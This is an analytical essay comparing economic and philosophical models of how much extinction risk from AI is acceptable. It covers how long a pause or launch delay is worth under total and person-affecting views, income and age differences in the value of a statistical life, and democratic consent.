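*Astronomical Waste* applies the total view to delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Bostrom estimates that if ten billion people could live around each of its roughly ten trillion stars, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost with every second of delay.

Bostrom concludes that safety should take priority over the fastest possible progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years wastes only about 1 percent of the time available. Reducing the risk of never reaching them by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

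The argument doesn't depend on humanity settling other galaxies. If humanity would survive for another T years, all equally good, then one percentage point of extinction risk is about as bad for later generations as a delay of T/100 years. A thousand more years on Earth would be enough to justify waiting ten years to reduce the risk by one point. Counting more stars and people increases both losses by the same factor, so it doesn't change the comparison.

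The 2003 paper also considers the person-affecting view, under which its advice changes. If people now alive could survive to enjoy the benefits, speed matters to them, but they have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom's 2026 paper works out that balance and sets future people aside. His two papers are therefore consistent, but they have opposite implications for a government considering a long delay. Anyone who takes the 97 percent as a verdict on AI is assuming that extinction matters only to the people it kills.

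### What a government can ask of people now alive

Health services compare treatments by their cost per year of life saved. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) applied this kind of analysis to asteroid impacts and counted the value of all future human lives.

Counting future generations can greatly lower the estimated cost of saving a year of life. Suppose a programme costs $100 billion and lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a forum post, estimates that extinction would cost people now alive 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in all. The programme would save 247 million of those years on average, at about $400 each. If, without extinction, ten billion people would be alive in each of the next million years, the programme would save ten trillion years on average, at one cent each.

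By comparison, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its best programmes save a year of life for about $100, according to a *Summary* of work by the philosopher David Thorstad. A donor who counted only existing people would choose those programmes over paying $400 per year of life. A US health agency would readily pay $400, since American analysts often use a threshold of $50,000 for a year of healthy life.

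The same method can produce absurd budgets. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) reports a calculation that values every present and future life at only $50,000. Extinction would then cost $150 quintillion, which would justify spending up to $750 trillion a year on asteroid defence, more than nine times the size of the world economy. Matheny reached a much lower figure, $16 billion to $32 billion a year, by using ordinary values of a statistical life and assuming that humanity had only a generation left.

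Shulman and Thornley say that the argument from future generations "overshoots". A democratic government could not make its citizens bear extreme costs for tiny reductions in risk, because it would lose their support. They propose that governments instead fund whatever passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

Their main example is a set of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They expect the measures to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range at the time, that is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7 percent. About 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. With assumptions they consider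 more realistic (a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million a life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The 0.1-point figure is the weak part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and argue that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. That is plausible for the whole set of measures, but it is little evidence about AI, because by their accounting AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion of the money and nearly all the rest would go to biological threats.

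They also argue that a government that gave the future full weight would make humanity only slightly safer than one that followed the ordinary test, because the cheapest measures already pass that test and each one makes the next less useful. In their example, a disaster happens only if two things go wrong, each with a 10 percent chance, so the total risk is 1 percent. Halving the first chance cuts the risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the second cuts it by only a quarter of a point.

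Defenders of longtermism, which gives the far future great weight, reply that valuing people equally does not require unlimited sacrifice. Most people think that foreigners' lives matter as much as their neighbours', yet they accept limits on what a government may take from its citizens to help people abroad. This is a fair reply to the charge of overshooting but, as Thornley has pointed out, an official cannot work out from a general limit on sacrifice how large a fall in risk should justify each billion dollars.

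The claim that the two policies nearly coincide is much less convincing for a pause. It holds for vaccines and laboratory safety because those measures mostly cost money. A pause in AI could also shorten the lives of people alive today, and in that case the table above shows the two kinds of planner differing widely. Shulman and Thornley list slowing down technologies that pose even very small risks among the measures that would burden people today. A pause could still pass their test if it did not also delay medicine that would save many lives. On their cautious figures, reducing risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth a little over 2 percent of a year's US GDP.

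They would also let the future count through what citizens are willing to pay for it. If, for illustration, Americans gave an average of $5 a year for later generations, that would raise $1.65 billion a year, enough for large refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could start again. But removing a 1 percent extinction risk is worth $2,500 a year to each person for their own sake. The $5 is 0.2 percent of that, so concern on that scale would hardly change a decision about AI.

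### A future full of other dangers

F depends on how long humanity would last after surviving AI. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that people who think extinction is likely should expect a short future, which makes surviving any one danger less valuable.

In his simplest model, every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction, R. The expected future is worth (1 − R)/R centuries, which is four centuries at a risk of 20 percent a century and nearly a thousand at 0.1 percent. Removing all of this century's risk is never worth more than one extra century, because the next century carries the same risk.

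Continuing risk has a large effect on the AI cut-off. At 20 percent a century, it leaves four centuries of future lives and shortens the long lives AI might bring from 1,400 years to about 340. The cut-off in the now-or-never choice is then 41 percent, compared with 1.3 percent if the continuing risk is 0.1 percent a century. (Both cut-offs are calculated from Thorstad's model and Bostrom's, assuming no benefit from AI to later generations.) So a planner who gives future people full weight might still accept a large risk from AI if other dangers would soon destroy humanity anyway.

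The value of reducing existential risk now depends heavily on whether the danger passes, and how soon. Thorstad considers a "time of perils", in which the risk is 20 percent a century at first and later falls to 0.1 percent a century. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, lowering this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 percent, is worth 16 centuries of human life. If it lasts twenty centuries, the same reduction is worth only 0.4 centuries, because humanity will probably not survive to reach the safer period.

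Thorstad thinks the usual arguments that the dangerous period will be short are weak. One is that humanity will grow wiser, but he sees no sign of change on the scale required. Another is that richer societies will spend more on safety, as in Aschenbrenner's model. He objects that the model ties danger to consumption, whereas the worst risks come from new technology. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself will end the danger. In the comments on Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper, one reader objects that this possibility is the main reason people expect the danger to end. Another commenter, Wei Dai, doubts that a high risk could continue forever, since an advanced civilisation could build defences against every known threat. He puts the chance that some threat has no affordable defence at perhaps 20 percent.

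The future can have a high expected value even if nobody is confident that it will be safe. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* points out that Thorstad's result holds only if there is almost no chance that the risk ever falls close to zero. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the risk falls to 0.1 percent per century once AI arrives or is given up, and a 90 percent chance that it stays at 20 percent. The expected future is then about 103 centuries instead of four, and the cut-off falls from 41 percent to under 4 percent. Thorstad's argument is a strong reason to distrust estimates that assume a safe future, but its effect mostly disappears if there is even a small chance of one.

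Thorstad also points out that fertility has fallen below replacement as countries have grown richer, so later generations may be small, as Mathers (2025) explains in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*. Ryan Greenblatt replies in the same discussion that evolutionary selection will probably raise fertility again. Even a lasting halving of the population would only halve F, from 14,000 to 7,000, which would raise the cut-off from 8.8 to 16 percent.

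### One person in ten, or a one-in-ten chance of everyone

Jones notes that many people think a 10 percent chance of extinction is worse than the death of 10 percent of people, but his planner treats the two as equal.

Counting future generations is one way to explain the feeling that a 10 percent chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of one person in ten. If people have 40 years left on average, the death of one person in ten means a loss of 4 years per living person. A 10 percent chance of extinction carries the same expected loss plus a tenth of F, the number of years future generations would have lived per person alive today. If F is 14,000, the total expected loss is 1,404 years per living person, about 350 times as much.

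This assumes that the population recovers after the deaths. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) distinguishes recessions, floods and wars from extinction because recovery from them is possible. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, challenge Parfit's reasoning with standard population models. If a population always grows by a fixed percentage, for example, killing a tenth of it leaves every later generation a tenth smaller. The two disasters then cause the same loss of 1,404 years. Recovery seems more likely when land or other resources limit the population, since the surviving population has more room to grow, but recovery is a demographic assumption that does not follow from the total view.

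People can also think extinction is worse than the deaths it causes without believing that possible people have a claim to exist. It would end every language, family and unfinished project, and nobody would remember what earlier generations had done. If this makes extinction k times as bad as the loss to the people it kills, with both measured against a successful launch, the cut-off is divided by k. In Jones's second model with γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, a k of 2 lowers the cut-off from 4.9 to 2.4 percent. In Bostrom's comparison, a k of 11 lowers it from 97 to 8.8 percent, the same result as counting 14,000 years of future lives.

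Surveys suggest that many people think extinction is special, though their answers depend on what they are asked to consider. Shulman and Thornley cite one in which 23 percent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Those answers show how many people would put k above 1, but not whether they would put it at 2 or 1,000.

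## Rich and poor, old and young

Some people alive today have much more to gain from AI than others. Richer people lose more by dying early and gain less from economic growth, and the young can wait longer for a cure than the old. A planner who values everyone's life like an average American's will therefore misjudge what is good for most of the world.

### The same gamble at different incomes

In Jones's model, the value of a year of life rises with consumption. Jones therefore expects poor people, in the United States as well as abroad, to accept gambles with their lives that rich people would refuse. With γ = 2, 10 percent growth and a yearly hazard of 1 percent, running AI is worthwhile until consumption reaches about $63,000 a year. Someone who consumes $20,000 a year would want to run it for 11 years, at a total risk of 11 percent. The average American would stop after four and a half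 years, and anyone who consumes more than $63,000 would never start.

The table applies Jones's second model, the single gamble on 10 percent growth, to people at different levels of consumption. The discount rate is 2 percent for everyone. (These figures, like the other calculations in this section, follow from the published formulas but do not appear in the papers.)

| Consumption per year | v, γ = 2 | δ*, γ = 2 | v, γ = 1 | δ*, γ = 1 |
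|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 13 | 2.4% | 6.7 | 34% |
| $40,000 | 6 | 4.9% | 6 | 36% |
| $20,000 | 2.5 | 10% | 5.3 | 39% |
| $10,000 | 0.75 | 21% | 4.6 | 42% |
| $4,000 | −0.3 | 62.5% | 3.7 | 46% |
| $800 | −0.9 | no limit | 2.1 | 56% |

With γ = 2, halving consumption roughly doubles the cut-off. With logarithmic utility, rich and poor nearly agree.

An average can hide this disagreement. Suppose a fifth of people consume $40,000 a year and the rest consume $8,000. With γ = 2, the cut-off is 4.9 percent for the richer group and 27 percent for the poorer one. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare gets 22 percent, while one who uses the average consumption of $14,400 gets 14 percent.

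All of this assumes that AI raises everyone's consumption by the same percentage. Poverty makes people more willing to accept the risk only if they share in the gains. If consumption rose only in rich countries, the poor would face the same chance of death with no extra consumption, and their cut-off would be zero unless AI also lengthened their lives.

### Where the American calibration fails

The negative values in the table are a serious problem. With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which is negative when consumption is below one-seventh of the US level, or about $5,700 a year. In the model, a year of life below that line is worse than being dead. Below $11,400, v is less than Rosen's minimum of 1. With logarithmic utility, v is negative only below about $100 a year.

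Many people live below the higher line. Jones puts US living standards at about 50 times those of the least developed countries, which would mean consumption of roughly $800 a year there. At that level, with γ = 2, welfare is negative even if AI delivers 10 percent growth forever, so the planner would prefer extinction to a future with or without that growth.

The problem may extend well beyond the poorest countries. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, scale the US value of a statistical life in proportion to national income. Their results imply that average income in 2015 was about 12.5 percent of the US level in upper-middle-income countries, 4 percent in lower-middle-income countries and 1 percent in low-income countries, all below one-seventh. These incomes are at market exchange rates. Adjusting for lower prices would raise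 them, perhaps enough to lift the upper-middle-income group above one-seventh, but would not do the same for the poorest countries.

People in these countries clearly want to live and try to avoid danger. The same curve gave negative scores to Americans of 1870. It may still be a reasonable guide to what Americans with average incomes should accept, but a planner cannot use it for a decision that affects the whole world.

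### How the price of safety varies with income

The income elasticity of the VSL is the percentage by which it rises when income rises by 1 percent. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* draws on 3,870 estimates from 49 countries and reports that most elasticities are at or slightly above 1. The elasticities for low- and middle-income countries range from 1.16 to 2.14. Viscusi and Masterman find elasticities of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1 elsewhere.

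These figures help in choosing γ, because the elasticity in Jones's model is γ + 1/v. For an average American, that is 2.17 with γ = 2 and 1.17 with logarithmic utility, so the comparisons between countries fit logarithmic utility much better. Taken literally, an elasticity of exactly 1 implies a γ of 0.83, which would raise the cut-off for 10 percent growth to 80 percent.

Countries differ in more than income, so comparisons between them are limited evidence of how the VSL changes as the same population gets richer, which is what matters for AI. Direct evidence on that is thin and contradictory. The OECD cites an income elasticity of 1.5 to 2.0 for the United States between 1940 and 1980, 3 for China between 2005 and 2016, and 0.77 for the Czech Republic over five years. The US range fits a γ of about 1.3 to 1.8. But people may also have come to care more about safety for reasons unrelated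 to income, which would make these elasticities too high.

Direct evidence from poorer countries is scarce. Robinson, Hammitt and O’Keeffe’s *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2019) found only 26 studies from the 172 countries that had counted as low- or middle-income at any time in the previous 20 years. Analysts usually take a value from a rich country and scale it down, as Viscusi and Masterman do. Their figures run from $45,000 in Burundi to $18.3 million in Bermuda.

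### Whether a poor country's lives should have a lower price

Pricing a life in Burundi at less than a two-hundredth of an American one will offend many people. The defence is that the VSL reflects what people would pay for their own safety, not what their lives are worth. Robinson and colleagues point out that Americans would pay almost $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, which is much or all of a year's income in some countries. If a government in one of those countries used the American figure, it would buy safety with money its citizens need for food.

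This is a good defence when the same people pay for the safety and benefit from it, but it is much weaker when a company in one country endangers people in another. People in Burundi, for example, are not choosing between food and protection from American AI. If an analyst simply adds up dollar values across the world, deaths in Burundi will hardly affect the total, and rich people's preferences will largely determine how much risk everyone bears.

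One response is to choose a different constant, ū, for each country, so that v is 6 for the average person everywhere. With γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, every country then has the same cut-off, 4.9 percent. But the utility scores are no longer comparable. If each person's starting year scores 6, someone whose consumption rises from $800 to $40,000 a year ends up with a score of 6.98, while an American who has always consumed $40,000 scores 6, even though both now consume the same amount.

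Another response is to use the same VSL for everyone. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, estimate a global average of $3.76 million for 2024, in dollars adjusted for differences in prices. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* also includes a global estimate, along with estimates for groups of countries. Using a single value treats deaths equally, but it doesn't reflect what each person would pay. Because the VSL depends on income, Pega and colleagues advise analysts to report separately who gains and who loses.

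Equity weights keep the local values but give more weight to a poor person's dollar. The weight is the ratio of US consumption to the person's own, raised to the power γ. Viscusi and Masterman's average VSL for low-income countries is $107,000, about one-ninetieth of their US figure. With γ = 1, the weight is about 90, which raises the value to $9.6 million, the US figure. With γ = 2, the weight is about 8,000 and the value is roughly $860 million.

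So equity weights produce equal values only if γ happens to match how the VSL varies with income. An analyst who wants to treat lives equally would do better to say so, use a common value for deaths, and apply the weights only to gains and losses of money. The weights would still make growth in poor countries count for much more than growth in rich ones.

### What age does to the value of life

Older people have fewer years left but often have more money to spend on safety, so in theory their VSL could be higher or lower than younger people's. Several studies find that VSL rises until middle age and then falls. One study of American car purchases, cited by the OECD, found values from $1.9 million to $19.2 million depending on age. Other studies find a steady decline with age or only a weak pattern.

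Before 2004, the EPA tried a lower value of life for older people in some supplementary calculations for air pollution rules. Critics attacked this as a "senior discount", and the lower value mattered because older people received most of the rules' benefits. The economists Joseph Aldy and Kip Viscusi argued that the value for each age group should depend on what people of that age would pay to reduce their risk of death, not on fairness or politics. That makes sense when the people a rule protects also pay for it, but a decision about AI also shifts risk from one age group to another, so fairness is hard to leave out.

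The difference is clearest in when to launch. Suppose superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone if launched today, and safety work lowers that risk by 10 percent a year. Bostrom's formula implies that, without discounting, someone with 10 years left should want to wait about four months, someone with 40 years left nine years, and someone with 60 years left almost 13 years. The formula understates how long the young should want to wait because it assumes a constant death rate, while a healthy 20-year-old is very unlikely to die in the next decade.

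### Giving priority to the worse off

Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. The old and the sick may die before a later launch, and the poor and the miserable have less to lose by risking their present lives. He then considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more morally if it goes to someone worse off. This goes beyond diminishing marginal utility, because a prioritarian would give $100 to a poor person over a rich one even if both would benefit equally.

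Giving priority to the worst off shortens the best delay if they are also the people with the most to gain from speed. In a population split evenly between people with 10 years left to live and people with 60, with the same risks as before, the best single launch date is about 4.2 years away. Counting the older group's gains and losses double changes this to 2.4 years, while counting the younger group's double changes it to 6.8.

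Bostrom points out that life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in average remaining years but does not close it. This answers the possible reply that people in poor countries can more easily wait because they are younger on average.

His conclusion also depends on what makes someone badly off in terms of lifespan, and he considers four views:

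- If people with few years left are worse off, the old get priority and the delay shortens.
- If people who have lived fewer years are worse off, the young get priority, which favours a longer delay.
- If people with shorter total lifespans are worse off, the delay probably shortens in rich countries, where Bostrom expects people now around 80 to have the shortest lives overall. In poor countries the effect is unclear.
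- If a life is "full" at about 70, the delay becomes significantly longer. The old have little left to gain, while an early launch could rob the young of a normal lifespan.

Bostrom rejects the second view with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just for having lived less. But both would die at the same age without the dose, so we can learn little from the example about choosing between the old and the young. If a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old would both die this year without the dose, and it would give either of them 20 more years, many people would give it to the 20-year-old.

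He also rejects the idea of a full life, because later years could be good if people stayed healthy. But that does not show that someone who has had 80 years has as strong a claim as someone who has had 20.

Using priority for the worse off to justify speed has a further problem. Bostrom judges who is worse off by how people would fare without superintelligence. But if the launch fails, the worst off will be the children it kills, because they will have had the shortest lives. A prioritarian who looks at how lives actually turn out would give great weight to that outcome and might want to wait longer.

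### Children, grandchildren and consent

Bostrom thinks old people's concern for their grandchildren and young people's concern for their elders roughly cancel out. He adds that giving priority to the old might even lengthen the delay slightly, because it also gives extra weight to the younger people they care about.

Parents' concern for their children and adults' concern for their parents may not be equally strong, however. A review cited by the OECD found that parents valued reducing their children's risk of death up to 4.66 times as much as reducing their own. Other reviews found the evidence too limited to set a premium for children, and the OECD reports no matching figure for how much adults would pay to protect their parents. Still, if concern for children is stronger than concern for parents, the difference favours a longer delay.

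Even a perfect calculation of everyone's interests would not settle who may accept the risk on their behalf. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who wants to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas the heads of AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

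Giving everyone a veto would amount to a ban, so Häggström asks for democratic consent from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. Some people would still have to bear a risk they had refused.

A vote would not remove the conflicts between groups either. If Jones's curve with γ = 2 were right about people on middle and low incomes, a worldwide majority might accept a risk several times higher than the average American would. Under logarithmic utility, the majority and the average American would disagree much less. Children, who have the most years at stake, could not vote.

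Voters would also have to know whether they were accepting a risk once or repeatedly. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction from continued AI development. If each new model carried a separate 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be just under half.

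## How long a delay is worth

Voters who refuse today's risk might accept a smaller one in a few years. The cut-offs so far are based on comparing launching AI with going without it, but deciding whether to pause requires comparing launching now with launching later. A pause is worthwhile only if the risk falls enough in the meantime to make up for the delay in growth and medical advances.

### What one year has to achieve

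Jones's second model can put a number on "enough". Suppose the extinction risk today is 5 percent, the effective discount rate is 2 percent and v is 6. The planner can launch now and get 10 percent growth, or let the economy grow at 2 percent for one more year and then launch. (The figures in this part are calculations from Jones's formulas.) With γ = 2, the steps are:

- A successful launch today is worth 350 − 8.33 = 341.67 points of utility. With a 95 percent chance of survival, launching now is worth 324.58.
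- A year of waiting gives people one more ordinary year, worth 5.95 points after discounting.
- A successful launch a year from now is worth 335.06 points today. People start 2 percent richer, but everything comes a year later.

If δ₁ is the risk after the delay, waiting is exactly as good as launching now when

5.95 + (1 − δ₁) × 335.06 = 324.58,

which gives δ₁ = 4.90 percent. The year of waiting therefore has to lower the risk by about 0.10 percentage points, or one-fiftieth of the total. So little is enough because an American's ordinary year already scores 6 out of a possible 7.

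| Case | Value of launching now | Break-even risk after a year | Fall needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 2 | 324.6 | 4.90% | 0.10 points |
| γ = 1.5 | 352.9 | 4.79% | 0.21 points |
| γ = 1 | 522.5 | 4.36% | 0.64 points |
| γ = 2, AI halves the death rate | 435.1 | 4.44% | 0.56 points |
| γ = 1, AI halves the death rate | 802.2 | 3.95% | 1.05 points |

If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, the first year lowers the risk by 0.5 points, which justifies the delay in the top two rows but not in the other three. If safety work removes a fifth, the delay is justified in every row except the last, where it falls just short.

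When AI brings faster growth, a delay must reduce risk by more to be worthwhile, mainly under logarithmic utility (γ = 1). If AI brings 30 percent growth instead of 10, the required reduction rises from 0.64 to 1.25 percentage points with γ = 1, but only from 0.10 to 0.15 points with γ = 2.

A lower starting risk also makes a delay harder to justify, because postponing a launch that will probably succeed gives up more expected benefit and there is less risk to remove. With γ = 2 and a starting risk of 1 percent, a one-year delay must cut the risk by 0.18 percentage points, nearly a fifth of the total, to be worthwhile. At a starting risk of 10 percent, it needs to cut the risk by almost nothing.

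The 0.10-point figure in the top row of the table is the right one if somebody is going to launch anyway. A 5 percent risk is slightly above the cut-off of 4.9 percent, so this planner would rather never launch than launch today. Waiting a year and launching at 4.90 percent is only as good as launching today. To be as good as never launching, the risk has to fall by 0.22 points, to 4.78 percent. That is below today's cut-off because a year of ordinary growth leaves people with slightly less to gain from AI.

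### Pauses of several years

Houlden's version of Jones's first model also allows for pauses. The economy grows at 2 percent a year when AI is off and 30 percent when it is running. While AI runs, the extinction hazard is 1 percent a year, which a pause can lower.

Houlden first tried a six-month pause that cuts the hazard to 0.95 or 0.9 percent a year. In the original results, the pause raised welfare only if utility had relatively little curvature and either the discount rate was low or the hazard fell to 0.9 percent. The best case increased the value of the future by 3.27 percent, and some of the others reduced it by around 0.4 percent.

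Houlden then let the planner choose how long to pause, with the hazard falling by 10 or 20 percent a year during the pause. In the original table, the optimal choice for the more curved utility functions was not to pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which had found local optima instead of global ones. It had selected pause lengths that were better than similar lengths, without checking whether very different lengths were better still. With the corrected code, the optimal pause is positive in some cases where the original table had zeros.

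In a separate calculation on the same assumptions, with γ = 2, ρ at 2 percent and the hazard falling by 10 percent a year, the best pause lasts about 14 years. Society then runs AI for about six years instead of two and a half, yet the total extinction risk is 1.5 percent instead of 2.4 percent. With γ = 3, the best pause is also about 14 years.

The long pause raises welfare only slightly, though, by about 1 percent with γ = 2 and 0.2 percent with γ = 3. With γ = 2, the first five years bring 60 percent of the gain. Because these planners expect little from growth, they would run AI so briefly that they face little danger even without a pause, and they would also lose little by waiting.

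The six-month results may also be too pessimistic. With ρ at 2 percent, the smaller reduction in the hazard gives a tiny gain for both γ = 2 and γ = 3. Houlden warns against taking any of the numbers too literally, and points out that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless people also invest in safety research.

### The best launch date for people now alive

The longer people would live after a successful launch, the stronger the case against waiting, because people who die before the launch miss all the extra years. Bostrom calculates the launch date that gives existing people the most expected years of life. They die at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. The extinction risk from launching starts at δ₀ and falls at the safety-progress rate s, so after t years it is δ₀e^(−st). If the risk falls by a fifth each year, s is −ln(0.8), or about 0.223.

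With pure time preference ρ, a person can expect this many discounted years of life:

L(t) = [1 − e^(−(m₀+ρ)t)]/(m₀ + ρ) + e^(−(m₀+ρ)t) × (1 − δ₀e^(−st))/(m₁ + ρ).

The first term covers the years before the launch. The second covers the years after it, and allows for the chance of dying first and the chance that the launch kills everyone. At the best date, a slightly longer wait makes no difference to L. Setting the derivative to zero gives

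(m₀ + ρ)(1 − δ) = sδ + (m₁ + ρ),

where δ is the risk on the launch date. The left side is the cost of waiting: some people die and the rest have to wait, which matters only if the launch would have worked. On the right, sδ is the gain in safety and m₁ + ρ is the value of the ordinary life that people live in the meantime. Solving for δ gives the risk at which to launch:

δ = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + s).

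The best wait is the time the risk takes to fall that far:

t* = (1/s) ln[δ₀(m₀ + ρ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If t* is negative, the risk is already low enough and the model recommends launching at once.

Bostrom uses annual death rates of 1 in 40 before launch and 1 in 1,400 after it. If the risk from launching falls by a fifth each year and there is no discounting, people should launch when the risk reaches 9.8 percent, which takes 3.2 years from a starting risk of 20 percent. With a discount rate ρ of 3 percent, they should wait until it reaches 8.7 percent, which takes 3.7 years. A starting risk of 5 percent is already below both levels, so there is no reason to wait.

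The starting risk affects how long the wait lasts but not the risk at launch, since it does not appear in the formula for the latter. Safety progress affects both. If there is no safety progress (s = 0), the formula gives the same 97 percent cut-off as the choice between launching now and never launching. If waiting lowers the risk by just 10 percent a year, people should wait whenever the risk is above 19 percent. Anyone who cites the 97 percent figure against a pause is therefore assuming that a pause would not lower the risk.

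### Why fast and slow progress both shorten the wait

The table gives the best wait, in years, without discounting. Most of the waits match Bostrom's published figures, and the 20 percent row comes from the formula.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | From 5% | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.3 |
| 10% | 19% | 0 | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 |
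| 20% | 9.8% | 0 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| 50% | 3.4% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

When the risk falls very slowly, another year of waiting loses many lives and removes hardly any risk, so people should launch unless the danger is extreme. If it falls very fast, they should wait until it is much lower, which takes only a year or two. The wait is longest at rates in between. From a starting risk of 50 percent, it peaks at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7 or 8 percent a year.

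(One of Bostrom's entries appears to be a slip. For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, his table has a wait of 14.3 years, the same as for 80 percent. His formula gives 31.)

Discounting makes the greatest difference when progress is slow. Setting ρ at 3 percent lengthens the best wait from zero to 29 years if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year. If the risk starts at 99 percent and falls by a tenth of a percent a year, the best wait grows from 58 years to 825. At a death rate of 1 in 40 a year, only about nine people out of today's eight billion would still be alive by then, so for this planner such a wait amounts to never launching.

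The better life would be after AI, the shorter the best wait. With ρ at 3 percent and a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 11.3 years if life is no better afterwards and 6.7 years if it is twice as good. The 6.7 years rises to 8.4 if extra years lose value as they accumulate (κ = 0.26). At this rate of progress and with this ρ, people should not launch at a risk above 34 percent, however good life would be afterwards.

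### Too many deaths in the model

Bostrom's death rate of 1 in 40 implies 200 million deaths in the first year in a population of eight billion. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of the population. Most people alive today are young enough that their deaths are decades away.

This matters because the cost of waiting another year depends on how many people die in that year. If death rates vary over time, the rule for when to launch keeps the same form, but m₀ becomes the death rate on the launch date. With 0.78 percent in place of 2.5, and a risk that falls by a fifth each year, people should launch at 3.0 percent instead of 9.8. The best wait from a starting risk of 20 percent grows from 3.2 years to about 8.4, and from 5 percent it grows from nothing to about two. The true figures are slightly lower because today's population ages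 while it waits. (These are calculations from Bostrom's model, without discounting.)

Even on the person-affecting view, and with 1,400-year lives to gain, a realistic death rate supports a pause of several years in cases where Bostrom's table recommends a short pause or none. Using a realistic rate matters much less for delays of several decades, because a large share of the people now alive would die during them.

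### When the aim is humanity's survival

A planner who cares only whether humanity survives would wait longer still. Damon Binder set out this version in 2021, in a simple model that Bostrom cites. A successful launch makes humanity safe for good. Until then, other dangers could end humanity at a yearly hazard h. If the launch comes after t years, the chance of getting through is

P(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − δ₀e^(−st)).

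The first factor is the chance of lasting until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch succeeds. A little more waiting lowers the first at rate h and raises the second by sδ. The two effects balance when

h(1 − δ) = sδ, so δ = h/(h + s).

This is Bostrom's rule with h in place of m₀, and with m₁ and ρ set to zero. The only change is in the harm from waiting, which is now the chance that something else ends humanity first instead of the deaths of existing people.

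If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, the rate in Stern's climate review, and the risk from AI falls by a fifth each year, the planner should wait until that risk is about 0.45 percent. This takes 17 years if the risk starts at 20 percent and nearly 11 if it starts at 5 percent. If the risk falls by only a tenth each year, the planner should launch when it reaches 0.94 percent, which takes 29 years from a starting risk of 20 percent.

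The background hazard is as uncertain as the risk from AI. If it were 1 percent a year, the best wait from a starting AI risk of 20 percent would be about seven years, close to the corrected wait for existing people. A government that fears for its own survival might use a higher number. If it put its chance of destruction at 5 percent a year, it would launch at an AI risk of 18 percent, forty times the level that is best for humanity. Sharing safety research could then backfire, because a technique that lowered the risk from 20 to 15 percent would give that government a reason to launch at once, when humanity would do better to wait.

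At today's death rate, more than a billion people would die during a 17-year wait. Binder's model doesn't count these deaths against waiting, because it considers only extinction. Bostrom's model leaves out everyone born later. Most people presumably care about both these deaths and future generations, so their preferred wait would fall somewhere between the two models' answers.

### The models side by side

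The next table assumes that safety progress cuts the risk by one-fifth each year in every model. Jones did not include safety progress in his second model, so the waits for his planner come from a version that adds it.

| What the planner counts | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people's years of life, Bostrom's death rate | 9.8% | 0 | 3.2 years |
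| The same, ρ = 3% | 8.7% | 0 | 3.7 years |
| The same, today's actual death rate, ρ = 0 | 3.0% | 2.2 years | 8.4 years |
| Jones's planner, γ = 1 | 3.0% | 2.3 years | 8.6 years |
| Jones's planner, γ = 2, AI halves the death rate | 2.6% | 2.8 years | 9.2 years |
| Jones's planner, γ = 2 | 0.6–0.7% | 9.0 years | 15.8 years |
| Humanity's survival, h = 1% | 4.3% | 0.7 years | 6.9 years |
| Humanity's survival, h = 0.1% | 0.45% | 10.8 years | 17.0 years |

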